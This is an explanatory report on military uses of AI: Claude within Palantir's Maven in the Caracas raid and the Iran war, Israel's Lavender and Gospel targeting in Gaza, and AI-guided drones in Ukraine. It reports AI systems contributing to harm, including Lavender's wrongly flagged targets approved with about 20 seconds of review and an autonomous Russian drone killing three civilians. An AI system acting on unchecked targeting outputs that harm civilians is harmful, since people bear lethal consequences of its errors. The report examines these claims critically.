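Palantir has published demonstrations of language models in military operations. In one from 2023, an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield, receives several possible courses of action and starts carrying one out. The scenario was fictional and the demonstration included features Palantir was still planning, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than of what officers were using in January 2026.

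### The kill chain, step by step

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains who does what at each step of the kill chain, using a description of American targeting by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. Accounts of AI "shortening the kill chain" rarely include this detail. The description applies to a planned bombing campaign, and other operations skip some of the steps or take them in a different order.

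A commander first asks for options, perhaps for disabling a country's air defences. Intelligence staff then build a database that may hold thousands of possible targets, and a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. Image software finds equipment in pictures. A language model can translate intercepted conversations, gather every mention of a site from years of reports, and point out where two reports conflict. Analysts confirm the software's findings and decide what belongs in the database. If they miss a change at a site, the error carries into the later steps, as apparently happened before an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war.

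According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can then use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. A database search could produce such a list if the user knew how to write the query, but a language model lets an officer ask in plain English and get reasons along with the list. Those reasons need checking, because a target's importance depends on the aims of the war, which are for the commander to decide.

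A specialist the military calls a weaponeer matches each target with a weapon. This is mostly calculation, which suits ordinary software better than a language model. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian's report that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on stocks and their past performance against similar targets. The Guardian also reported that the system uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. In Joshi's account, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes. Software could gather the facts for that advice or draft it, but a draft that already contains a conclusion may influence a lawyer who has little time.

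Planning staff turn the approved targets into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders that tell each unit what to do. These are long documents full of times, places and call signs. A language model can write first drafts, look for contradictions between them and revise them when the schedule changes. Commanders approve the plan, and crews carry it out.

After the strike, staff compare new images with old ones and read reports of the damage. A language model can summarise the reports, and Klare writes that the combined system can then produce a new list of targets within minutes. A person again decides whether to attack. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One. But the person who gives final approval may be choosing from a list that software has already searched, sorted and described.

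### What Claude could have done in Caracas

A raid to capture one man requires different planning from a bombing campaign. Planners need to know where he sleeps, who guards him, how the building is laid out and how soon reinforcements could arrive. They also have to get helicopters past the air defences, which is probably why the US bombed military sites in Caracas first.

The most likely use of Claude is reading and translating. Months of surveillance can produce more Spanish conversation than linguists have time to study, and a model could summarise it and pick out passages for them to check. This would match what Michael told CBS News shortly before the Iran war. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that he mentioned combining information from documents and making logistics more efficient, among other tasks. The operation to capture Maduro involved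 well over a hundred aircraft, so it needed a great deal of logistics.

Claude could also have helped write contingency plans, for example for a damaged helicopter or an empty compound. Axios's sources said that some of the use came during the raid itself, when an officer might have asked Claude to summarize incoming messages or check whether a new report contradicted the plan. Target lists seem a less likely use, because the planners had months to prepare and the sites they needed to hit were probably few enough for people to study one by one.

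Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly told Euronews that Claude's work in Venezuela and Iran was probably "more mundane", such as collecting or analysing satellite images. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, doubted whether such models were reliable enough for any military setting. That doubt is about whether the military should have used Claude, and isn't evidence that it didn't, since armed forces sometimes adopt equipment before it works well.

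These tasks are only possibilities, because no one who took part has described what they asked Claude to do. Outsiders can examine the fragments of a bomb but can't see the questions typed into a classified program. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called this "the zone of invisibility". Palantir's software may well have recorded the questions, and advocates of military AI present such records as an advantage, but nobody has released any from the raid.

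Evidence from Iran can only partly fill the gap. CSIS, which misdates Maduro's capture to February, names Maven as the system used in Iran but describes the software used in Venezuela only as an unspecified Palantir system. In early March The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research organisation, thought it likely that Claude ran within Maven in Iran, partly because of Claude's earlier use in Venezuela. Using Iran to show what happened in Venezuela would therefore be circular.

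### What is known about AI in the Iran war

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. That afternoon he gave the final order to attack Iran. American and Israeli forces struck the next morning, in an operation the US named Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

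The Wall Street Journal, again citing anonymous sources, soon reported that Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence in Timing Iran Strike* (2026) noted that Central Command would not comment on which systems it had used. Two unnamed people then told CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it.

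*Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*, in The Washington Post, gives the fullest account. Two people familiar with the system told the newspaper that, while the attack was being planned, "Maven, powered by Claude" suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates. One source said the system had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time work, and that the tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. The newspaper's sources said Claude had helped against terrorist plots and in the Maduro raid, but had not been used in a major war before.

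Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, as an add-on that helps other parts of Maven work together and makes them easier to use. It says Claude does not directly recommend targets. The main parts of Maven existed before Claude was added, and commanders used earlier versions during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan.

Much of this disagreement may be about wording. If an officer asked Claude for the most important radar stations in a region, Claude might search Maven's database, retrieve coordinates that other software had stored, and present a ranked list. It would be fair for the officer to say that Claude had suggested targets and for an engineer to say that the targets had come from elsewhere in Maven. The two accounts would conflict only if Claude had named places that no analyst or other program had already put in the database, and no public source describes that happening.

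Officials speaking on the record have mostly talked about AI in general terms. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that advanced AI tools could do in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not identify any of the systems. In April he said that he had met teams who used AI every day and that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

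In a talk at a Palantir conference on 12 March, Stanley described how Maven identifies a target, finds the unit best placed to strike it and proposes a course of action. Five days later, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported his remark that the Pentagon would need more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations. This is much firmer than anything on the record about Caracas because it comes from a named official responsible for the software, though he did not say what the military was using the products for.

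| Claim about the Iran war | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI tools helped staff to sort data and decide faster | Cooper, on the record |
| Humans make the final decision to shoot | Cooper, on the record |
| Maven helps to find targets and choose how to strike them | Stanley, on the record |
| Anthropic's products were in use in the operations | Stanley, on the record, in Bloomberg's paraphrase |
| Claude helped with target identification and simulations | Unnamed sources of the Wall Street Journal |
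| Maven with Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets | Two unnamed sources of The Washington Post |
| The tools evaluated strikes afterwards | One unnamed source of The Washington Post |

Trump's order gave agencies six months to phase out Claude, so Central Command could keep using it without disobeying, though many commentators treated its continued use as defiance or absurdity. One of the Post's sources said commanders had come to depend on the system so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic's chief executive had told the military to stop.

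Israel has its own targeting software, and CBS News could not establish whether Israeli forces also used Claude in 2026. During the earlier war of June 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped staff quickly sift the data from which they chose people and sites to attack. The officer's claim was only about sorting information and did not concern Claude. In August 2026, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, argued that American and Israeli calculations had relied on AI data as well as spies, and had failed, according to Hiru News' *Iran president says US, Israel used AI in attacks* (2026). He did not name an AI system.

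### Does the number of targets show that AI did the work?

The figure of 1,000 targets became the main evidence for AI's importance. The Washington Post's report opened with it and linked it to the most advanced AI that the US had used in war. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted the passage in Pakistan. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) went further, telling journalists that Claude had "recently helped the U.S. military strike 1000 targets" in a day. In Angelo's *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (2026), Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military targeting, argued that an attack of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI.

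Caine's account of the same day suggests other explanations, and he did not mention AI in his prepared remarks. He said the attack resulted from "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, hundreds of which had been planned in advance. Over the previous 30 days the US had moved two aircraft carriers and their escorts, hundreds of fighters and dozens of refuelling tankers into position. More than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave, while ships fired cruise missiles and ground forces fired long-range weapons. Cyber and space units had already disrupted Iran's communications and sensors.

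Software cannot replace any of these. However quickly it produces a list of targets, the number of strikes in a day still depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how well the defenders can resist. Some targets, such as factories, are also easy to find because they do not move. The White House counted about 1,450 sites belonging to Iran's defence industry among those struck in the first 38 days. Caine also did not define a target, so a base with ten buildings might count as one or as ten.

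The comparisons with earlier wars conflict. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day ten times what was possible before Maven Smart System, which would put the old limit at about 100. *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026), from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, cites unnamed experts who put the attack at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which would mean about 500 targets in a day fourteen years before Project Maven began. If both comparisons refer to targets struck, one must be badly wrong. The higher multiple may instead describe how quickly staff can process targets, since an unnamed official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it five times faster again. Processing targets ten times faster would not lead to ten times as many strikes unless the military also had enough weapons.

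American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by 11 March and more than 13,000 after 38 days. So the pace fell from 1,000 on the first day to between 400 and 500 a day until Cooper's video, and then to fewer than 300 a day. One would expect such a fall if the military had begun with a long list prepared in advance. It could also have been short of munitions, or of things worth bombing, and on 11 March Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". The number of targets hit on the first day is therefore poor evidence of the software's most impressive ability, which is making new lists in minutes.

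None of this rules out a role for AI. People may have used software to choose the "pre-planned" targets, and the Post's sources said Maven made its suggestions before the war. AI might also have mattered in ways that a count of targets would not show. The planners changed the time of the attack to catch a meeting of senior Iranian officials in Tehran, and such tools could save hours when rescheduling so many aircraft and missiles at short notice. They could also help staff approve strikes on mobile missile launchers before the launchers drive away. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how many targets staff found after the war began and how long each took to approve, compared with an operation that did not use Maven. The Pentagon has published neither figure.

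In GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026), Scott Bade, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the Pentagon "a giant office building" where most AI helps with maintenance, supplies and other administration. This fits Michael's description of how the department used Claude. It also fits the war, because striking hundreds of targets a day for weeks requires working aircraft and a steady supply of bombs. Stanley himself said in September that the military was "really good" at tactical uses but not at understanding the data behind its supply chains.

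### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon removed Claude gradually while the war in Iran continued. CBS News reported in mid-March that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's products there, despite having labelled the company a supply chain risk. But Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps technology project, told Janes on 20 March that the Corps had already decided its own staff would not use Claude within Maven.

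In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models, and that everything on Maven or other Palantir software had moved "months ago". According to Vincent, he said Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than both. Later that month an appeals court upheld the exclusion of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

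Michael was in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells software on the promise that customers can change models easily, so neither was likely to report problems. But their account fits Maven's growth. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official told a conference the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. That growth came while Claude was being removed from the system. The commanders whom one of the Post's sources described as dependent in March may have depended more on Maven, or on having some capable language model, than on Claude in particular.

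If Michael is right that the change of models happened "months ago", any language model that helped American staff through Maven by late summer was probably not Claude. This affects how to read later reports about the war with Iran. The two countries signed a memorandum in mid-June that was supposed to help wind down the war, but strikes followed, and The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported in August that Iran's leaders had spent the two months since the memorandum preparing for a bigger fight.

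Military users did not necessarily get the full benefit of the newer models. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose chatbot service. GenAI.mil users could not build agents or connect the software to their email.

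## How was AI used in Gaza and Ukraine?

Commentators often described Gaza, Ukraine and Venezuela as parts of one trend, though nobody has reported that Claude had a role in Gaza or Ukraine. In Gaza, the Israeli military used software that proposed buildings and people to attack. In Ukraine, both armies mostly use AI to steer small drones after jamming cuts them off from their pilots. In *AI at War*, an essay for a Canadian think tank, Lamensch calls the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran "laboratories for a new kind of warfare" and mentions the Maduro raid in the same paragraph as drones, facial recognition and cloud computing. These technologies work very differently and leave different decisions to their users.

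### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to bomb. According to The Conversation, +972 Magazine, an online publication run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported in 2023 that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants. The main source on it is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. Engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to identify features they tended to share. It then used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to give each person a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses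 could raise the rating. Officers chose the rating above which someone counted as a suspect.

The third program, Where's Daddy, tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their homes. Abraham's sources said that suspects were easiest to find at home, so the army often bombed them there, usually at night, when their families were likely to be with them.

Such software appealed partly because it reduced the need for staff. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name that described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Lavender can speed up the finding by producing names quickly, but approval remains a bottleneck unless officers also spend less time on each name, which Abraham's sources said they did.

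All three are decision-support systems, and an officer had to authorise each strike. Fortune (2024) contrasted them with the "Terminator-style" weapons that much of the earlier coverage had focused on.

### What the six officers described

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. They said the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks, and that at its peak the software had marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then gave general approval to use the lists. Officers no longer had to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

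One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Vision of Humanity (2026), a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, explains that the two armed groups do not recruit women, so a woman's name on the list was an obvious mistake.

Two of the sources said that in the early weeks the army would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. It sometimes accepted more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. Officers also preferred to use unguided bombs, which can bring down a whole house, on junior suspects because they did not want to waste expensive precision weapons on unimportant people.

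Later writers have overgeneralized some of this reporting. Lamensch writes that approvals often took less than 20 seconds, but Abraham's figure came from one officer's estimate of how long he usually took. His estimate may have been typical, since others also described themselves as rubber stamps, but nobody has published records of approval times.

### The army's denial and what has come out since

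The Israeli military told +972 that it did not use AI to incriminate people. It described the programs as "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination" and said that an analyst had to examine every target independently. +972 had shared its material with the Guardian before publication. In a statement to the Guardian, the military said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied having an AI system that predicts whether someone is a terrorist.

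A recorded lecture makes that last denial hard to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Colonel Yoav", told an audience at Tel Aviv University about software that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021 and had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads. This closely matches the officers' description of Lavender. But the colonel also said, as the army does, that people make the final decisions, so the dispute is mostly about how carefully people made them. The evidence on that is still the officers' testimony on one side and the army's description of its own rules on the other. Both could be accurate if officers did not follow the rules.

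No outside investigator has examined Lavender or its list. Journalists' findings since 2024 concern the American companies that supply computing to the Israeli military. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that by March 2024, well before the raid on Caracas, the military's use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the agency, the military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, and staff could check the results against Israel's own targeting systems.

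In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, found evidence for parts of the report, and in September cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Few suppliers have restricted services to a military customer during a war. Commentators on the Maduro raid rarely mentioned Microsoft's decision, though it came about five months before the dispute over Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude became public.

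According to Coda Story, Francesca Albanese, the United Nations special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, accused Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2025 of being "complicit in genocide" for providing cloud storage to the Israeli military. Israel rejects the charge of genocide. Coda Story adds that Anthropic has been much more deeply involved with the American military. That is fair in the sense that staff used Claude inside a targeting program. But an entire targeting system may depend on recordings that a storage company holds, so the depth of a company's involvement is a poor measure of how much harm it makes possible.

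### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked (10 per cent) had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none.

The 10% is the share of people on Lavender's list who were wrongly marked as militants. Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people out of some 2.3 million, so it correctly left out more than 99.8% of those who were not militants. Both figures describe the same performance. Because militants are a small part of the population, even a tiny rate of false alarms among everyone else puts many innocent people on the list.

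The estimate of 3,700 is also rough. If the sample had contained 300 names, sampling error would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The staff who checked the sample compared it with other intelligence, which might also have been wrong. The list also kept changing. One of Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, which led the software to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured under one definition is a poor guide to the errors in a list drawn up under another.

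The 20-second check, which confirmed that each target was a man, would have removed some mistakes. If the mistakes had fallen equally on men and women, it would have caught half of them and left about 1,850. It probably caught fewer, because Lavender was trained on the habits of men and was more likely to mark other men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. A proper review of the intelligence on each person would have taken far longer, which is presumably why the army dropped it.

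The calculation doesn't give a number of deaths, because nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, and some attacks missed their target. One source said he had bombed houses when the suspect was not at home, because hours could pass between the alert and the strike and nobody checked again. The 10% does not include such mistakes.

It also excludes the people who died alongside a suspect. Multiplying the list by the lower allowance of 15 civilians gives 555,000, almost a quarter of Gaza's population, so the allowance was clearly a limit for individual strikes and not an average. Still, it affected what could happen in any one strike more than the error rate did. Even with a flawless list, the army could have knowingly killed 15 of a junior militant's relatives and neighbours. Commanders, not a program, set that limit, and its legality depends on proportionality.

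### How AI steers a drone in Ukraine

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Pictures and commands travel by radio. Both armies jam the signals, and a drone that loses its link near the target usually crashes. AI guidance addresses this with a small onboard computer.

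The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it on the screen. The software then compares each new camera image with the previous one, works out where the target has moved, and adjusts the course to keep it in view, so the drone no longer needs the radio link. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the software steers the drone this way for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The software also helps when the pilot is tired, frightened or badly trained.

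Other programs recognise objects. Developers train small models on limited sets of pictures, so that the models can run on a cheap chip and be retrained quickly to recognise new camouflage. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, such software can identify equipment from about one kilometre away in combat and two in good conditions. Soldiers can learn to use some drones with this software in half an hour.

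CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a target takes six or seven drones on average at a 15% success rate and between one and two at 75%. But the people CSIS interviewed included manufacturers who want to sell the software. CSIS also notes that the Ukrainian military expects a hit within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point.

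AI is only one way around jamming. Some drones instead trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to block. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, traces the first documented use of these drones to Russia in March 2024. By January 2026, their usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres. The fibre adds weight and catches on trees, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

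### How many drones use AI?

Drones cause most of the casualties in the Ukraine war. Molloy puts their share at about 80% of battlefield casualties, and Vision of Humanity puts it at 96% of Russia's 35,551 casualties in March 2026. The figures cover different periods, and the second probably comes from the Ukrainian government, which wants to show that its drones work.

Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, about 10,000, or around half of one per cent, definitely used AI guidance. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* presents 35,000 Russian casualties a month as a sign that Ukraine is using AI on a large scale. Ukraine may well be doing so, but the casualty figure isn't evidence of it, because drones flown by human pilots kill in the same way.

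The 2024 share is now out of date. The newsletter Trench Art says FPV drones began to receive AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by "middle strike" drones, which reach targets well behind the front. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, AI helps these drones navigate without reliable GPS and identify targets at the end of the flight. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that they cost only thousands of dollars each and that analysts counted 130 strikes by them on Russian supply vehicles in May.

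The best recent figure on AI use in Ukraine's drones is for the Hornet, an American model with a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 of them in three months, or about 3,300 a month, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Molloy reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so if the total has not fallen, Hornets make up less than 2% of it. Other models also use AI, so the share of all drones that use it must be higher, but no published source gives that share.

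Reports also use "autonomous" for several abilities. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass in September that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly autonomously along pre-programmed routes. Such a drone resembles a cruise missile in that it flies to a place someone chose before launch and doesn't have to recognise anything.

### Software that combines battlefield data

Ukraine also has software that does some of what Maven does for American commanders. Its defence ministry's Delta system combines reports from drones and other sources into a shared map of both armies' positions. An acoustic network called Zvook detects aircraft and missiles, and a program called Griselda extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. CSIS says AI has replaced 99% of the human labour in this kind of sound and text analysis. Claude most plausibly did the same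 kind of work in Caracas, so Griselda is probably the closest Ukrainian parallel to Claude's role in the raid, although commentators usually mentioned drones.

American companies have also supplied tools. Lamensch writes that Palantir provided software that combines satellite images with drone video to support targeting, and that Clearview AI's facial recognition helped identify Russian soldiers and the dead.

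The US also tried out Maven in the war in Ukraine. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who led the American effort to support Ukraine from Germany in 2022, called the conflict its "laboratory". According to Vision of Humanity, the version supplied to Ukraine gave commanders a clearer picture of Russian movements but left out sensitive information, precise targeting data and the most advanced functions.

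The New York Times reported in 2025 that American officers in Wiesbaden had given Ukraine the locations of Russian forces. The Ukrainians then decided what to attack. So Maven contributed to strikes in Ukraine even though the United States kept its most capable version to itself. The officers called the locations "points of interest" instead of targets, which helped Washington keep some distance from the results.

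### Russian drones that choose their own targets

Russia uses AI guidance too. Its Lancet drone, which has carried out more than 4,000 strikes since July 2022, can carry a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Vision of Humanity says the upgraded Lancet can select targets from preset categories without an operator. That may describe what the equipment can do more than how soldiers normally use it. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that drones with such software still needed a person to identify the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, says that until recently both sides used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target.

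On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone that appears to have been using AI to find its target exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that the operators had sent the drone to the station, where it was supposed to find a propane tank on its own. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

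The investigators had several reasons to think nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniya drones from these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the module was not encrypted, so the experts could see images of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but said it does not sell them in Russia and cannot trace every resale.

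This is unusually good evidence about military AI, though all the technical examination came from Ukraine, a party to the war. Meduza also points out that the newspaper photographed the wreckage of two other drones, and that the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. But the absence of radio signals supports the evidence of the missing antennas, and it would be odd to put a computer full of terrain images in a drone flown by a pilot.

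*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and other news reports described the drone as fully autonomous. By the investigators' account, it chose what to attack after launch, so it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But the operators had already put those three people in danger by choosing a petrol station where civilians were likely to be. Better software might have hit the propane and killed more people.

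It is unclear how common such attacks are. Ukrainian officials say Russia has tested the drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported their use in large numbers. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

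Nvidia computers have turned up in other Russian weapons, but they are weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than the Molniya's code. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) said only that a module in the new S-71 cruise missile "may indicate" the use of AI. A missile could use the same computer to stay on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported in November that Russia was putting the computers into several types of weapon. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* counts 705 components relevant to AI in recovered Russian drones and traces more than half to firms based in the US. As with the Israeli military's cloud contracts, ordinary commercial technology is being used in a war, but here the supplier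 never agreed to the sale.

### The four conflicts compared

| Conflict | Type of system | What a person decides | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | A language model, reportedly used through Palantir | Unknown in detail; no report says Claude chose targets | Weak: unnamed sources, and no account of the task |
| Iran | Maven, which finds and ranks targets, with a language model added | Which targets to strike | Good for Maven's use, weaker for what Claude did |
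| Gaza | Software that proposes buildings, scores people and tracks when they are at home | The threshold for suspicion, the civilian deaths to accept, and each strike | Fairly good: six officers and a recorded lecture, but the army disputes the account |
| Ukraine, most AI-guided drones | Image software that steers the last stretch | The target, before the software takes over | Good: interviews, wreckage and widespread use |
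| Ukraine, Molniya attack of July 2026 | Image software that picks the final target | The place to attack and the kinds of object to look for | Fairly good: wreckage and code, but examined by one side |

Coda Story wrote that Israel had used "similar AI systems" in Gaza to those the Americans used in Iran. The comparison is reasonable for Maven and Gospel, which both help staff produce targets faster than they could by hand. It fits Claude and Lavender poorly, because Claude can summarise a suspect's file in words that an officer can check against the original documents. Lavender produces a rating, and an officer who wants to check it has to review the intelligence from the start.

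Recognising a tank in a drone's pictures is easier than identifying a member of an armed group, which is Lavender's task. Anyone who sees the picture can tell whether the drone's software has recognised a tank correctly. Membership of an armed group is not visible, and a police officer or a militant's cousin may have much the same contacts and phone habits as a fighter. The drone can still be wrong about who is nearby, as happened at the petrol station, but its developers can test it on pictures whose contents they know. The Israeli army could test Lavender only against its other intelligence.

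In all four cases, software took over work that people used to do, but the reasons differ, and so would the remedies. Ukrainian pilots let the software steer because jamming would otherwise waste the drone, and a fibre-optic cable can solve the same problem while leaving a person in control. The Israeli officers faced no such technical obstacle. They had access to the intelligence behind each name, but said the army allowed them not to read it.

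## How reliable is AI advice to commanders, and what can go wrong?

In Gaza, software let officers read less of the intelligence behind each target. Supporters of AI advice hope it will instead help staff take in more information, decide sooner and make fewer mistakes. The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from exercises that armed forces ran themselves. Much of the evidence about the risks comes from surveys of people who had never commanded troops, and from games that language models played against each other.

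Speed is the benefit officers mention most. Klare reports that American officials value Maven because staff can choose new targets quickly enough to stop Iran's forces from rebuilding. The software also lets fewer people do the work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. The software may also help armed forces combine their scattered data, which *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes as a continuing struggle.

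People can also err by dismissing correct output from software. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information.

### The Air Force exercise

An essay on the progressive American site Common Dreams says that in a US Air Force targeting exercise in January, an AI system was over 100 times faster than people at planning, and 97% of its plans were viable, compared with 48% of theirs. The percentages match the Air Force's own account, but the speed figure doesn't, and the date is wrong.

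The Air Force held the exercise, called DASH 3, in Las Vegas in September 2025 and published the results in January. Six companies and one Air Force team brought planning software, and military personnel from the US, Canada and Britain took part. The task was to propose courses of action, which are outline plans for using the available aircraft, weapons and other equipment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists some of the problems, including a standard airstrike and the much less familiar task of protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

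*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account by Henley, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, called the tools "up to 90% faster". A 90% cut in time would leave about two minutes, whereas a time under one minute is at least 19 times faster.

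The larger number may come from an earlier exercise, DASH 2. Breaking Defense reported that people in that exercise produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 120 times faster. But the 97% figure comes from the later exercise. Major General Robert Claude, who has no connection with the AI model, told reporters that not all of the AI-generated plans from DASH 2 would work.

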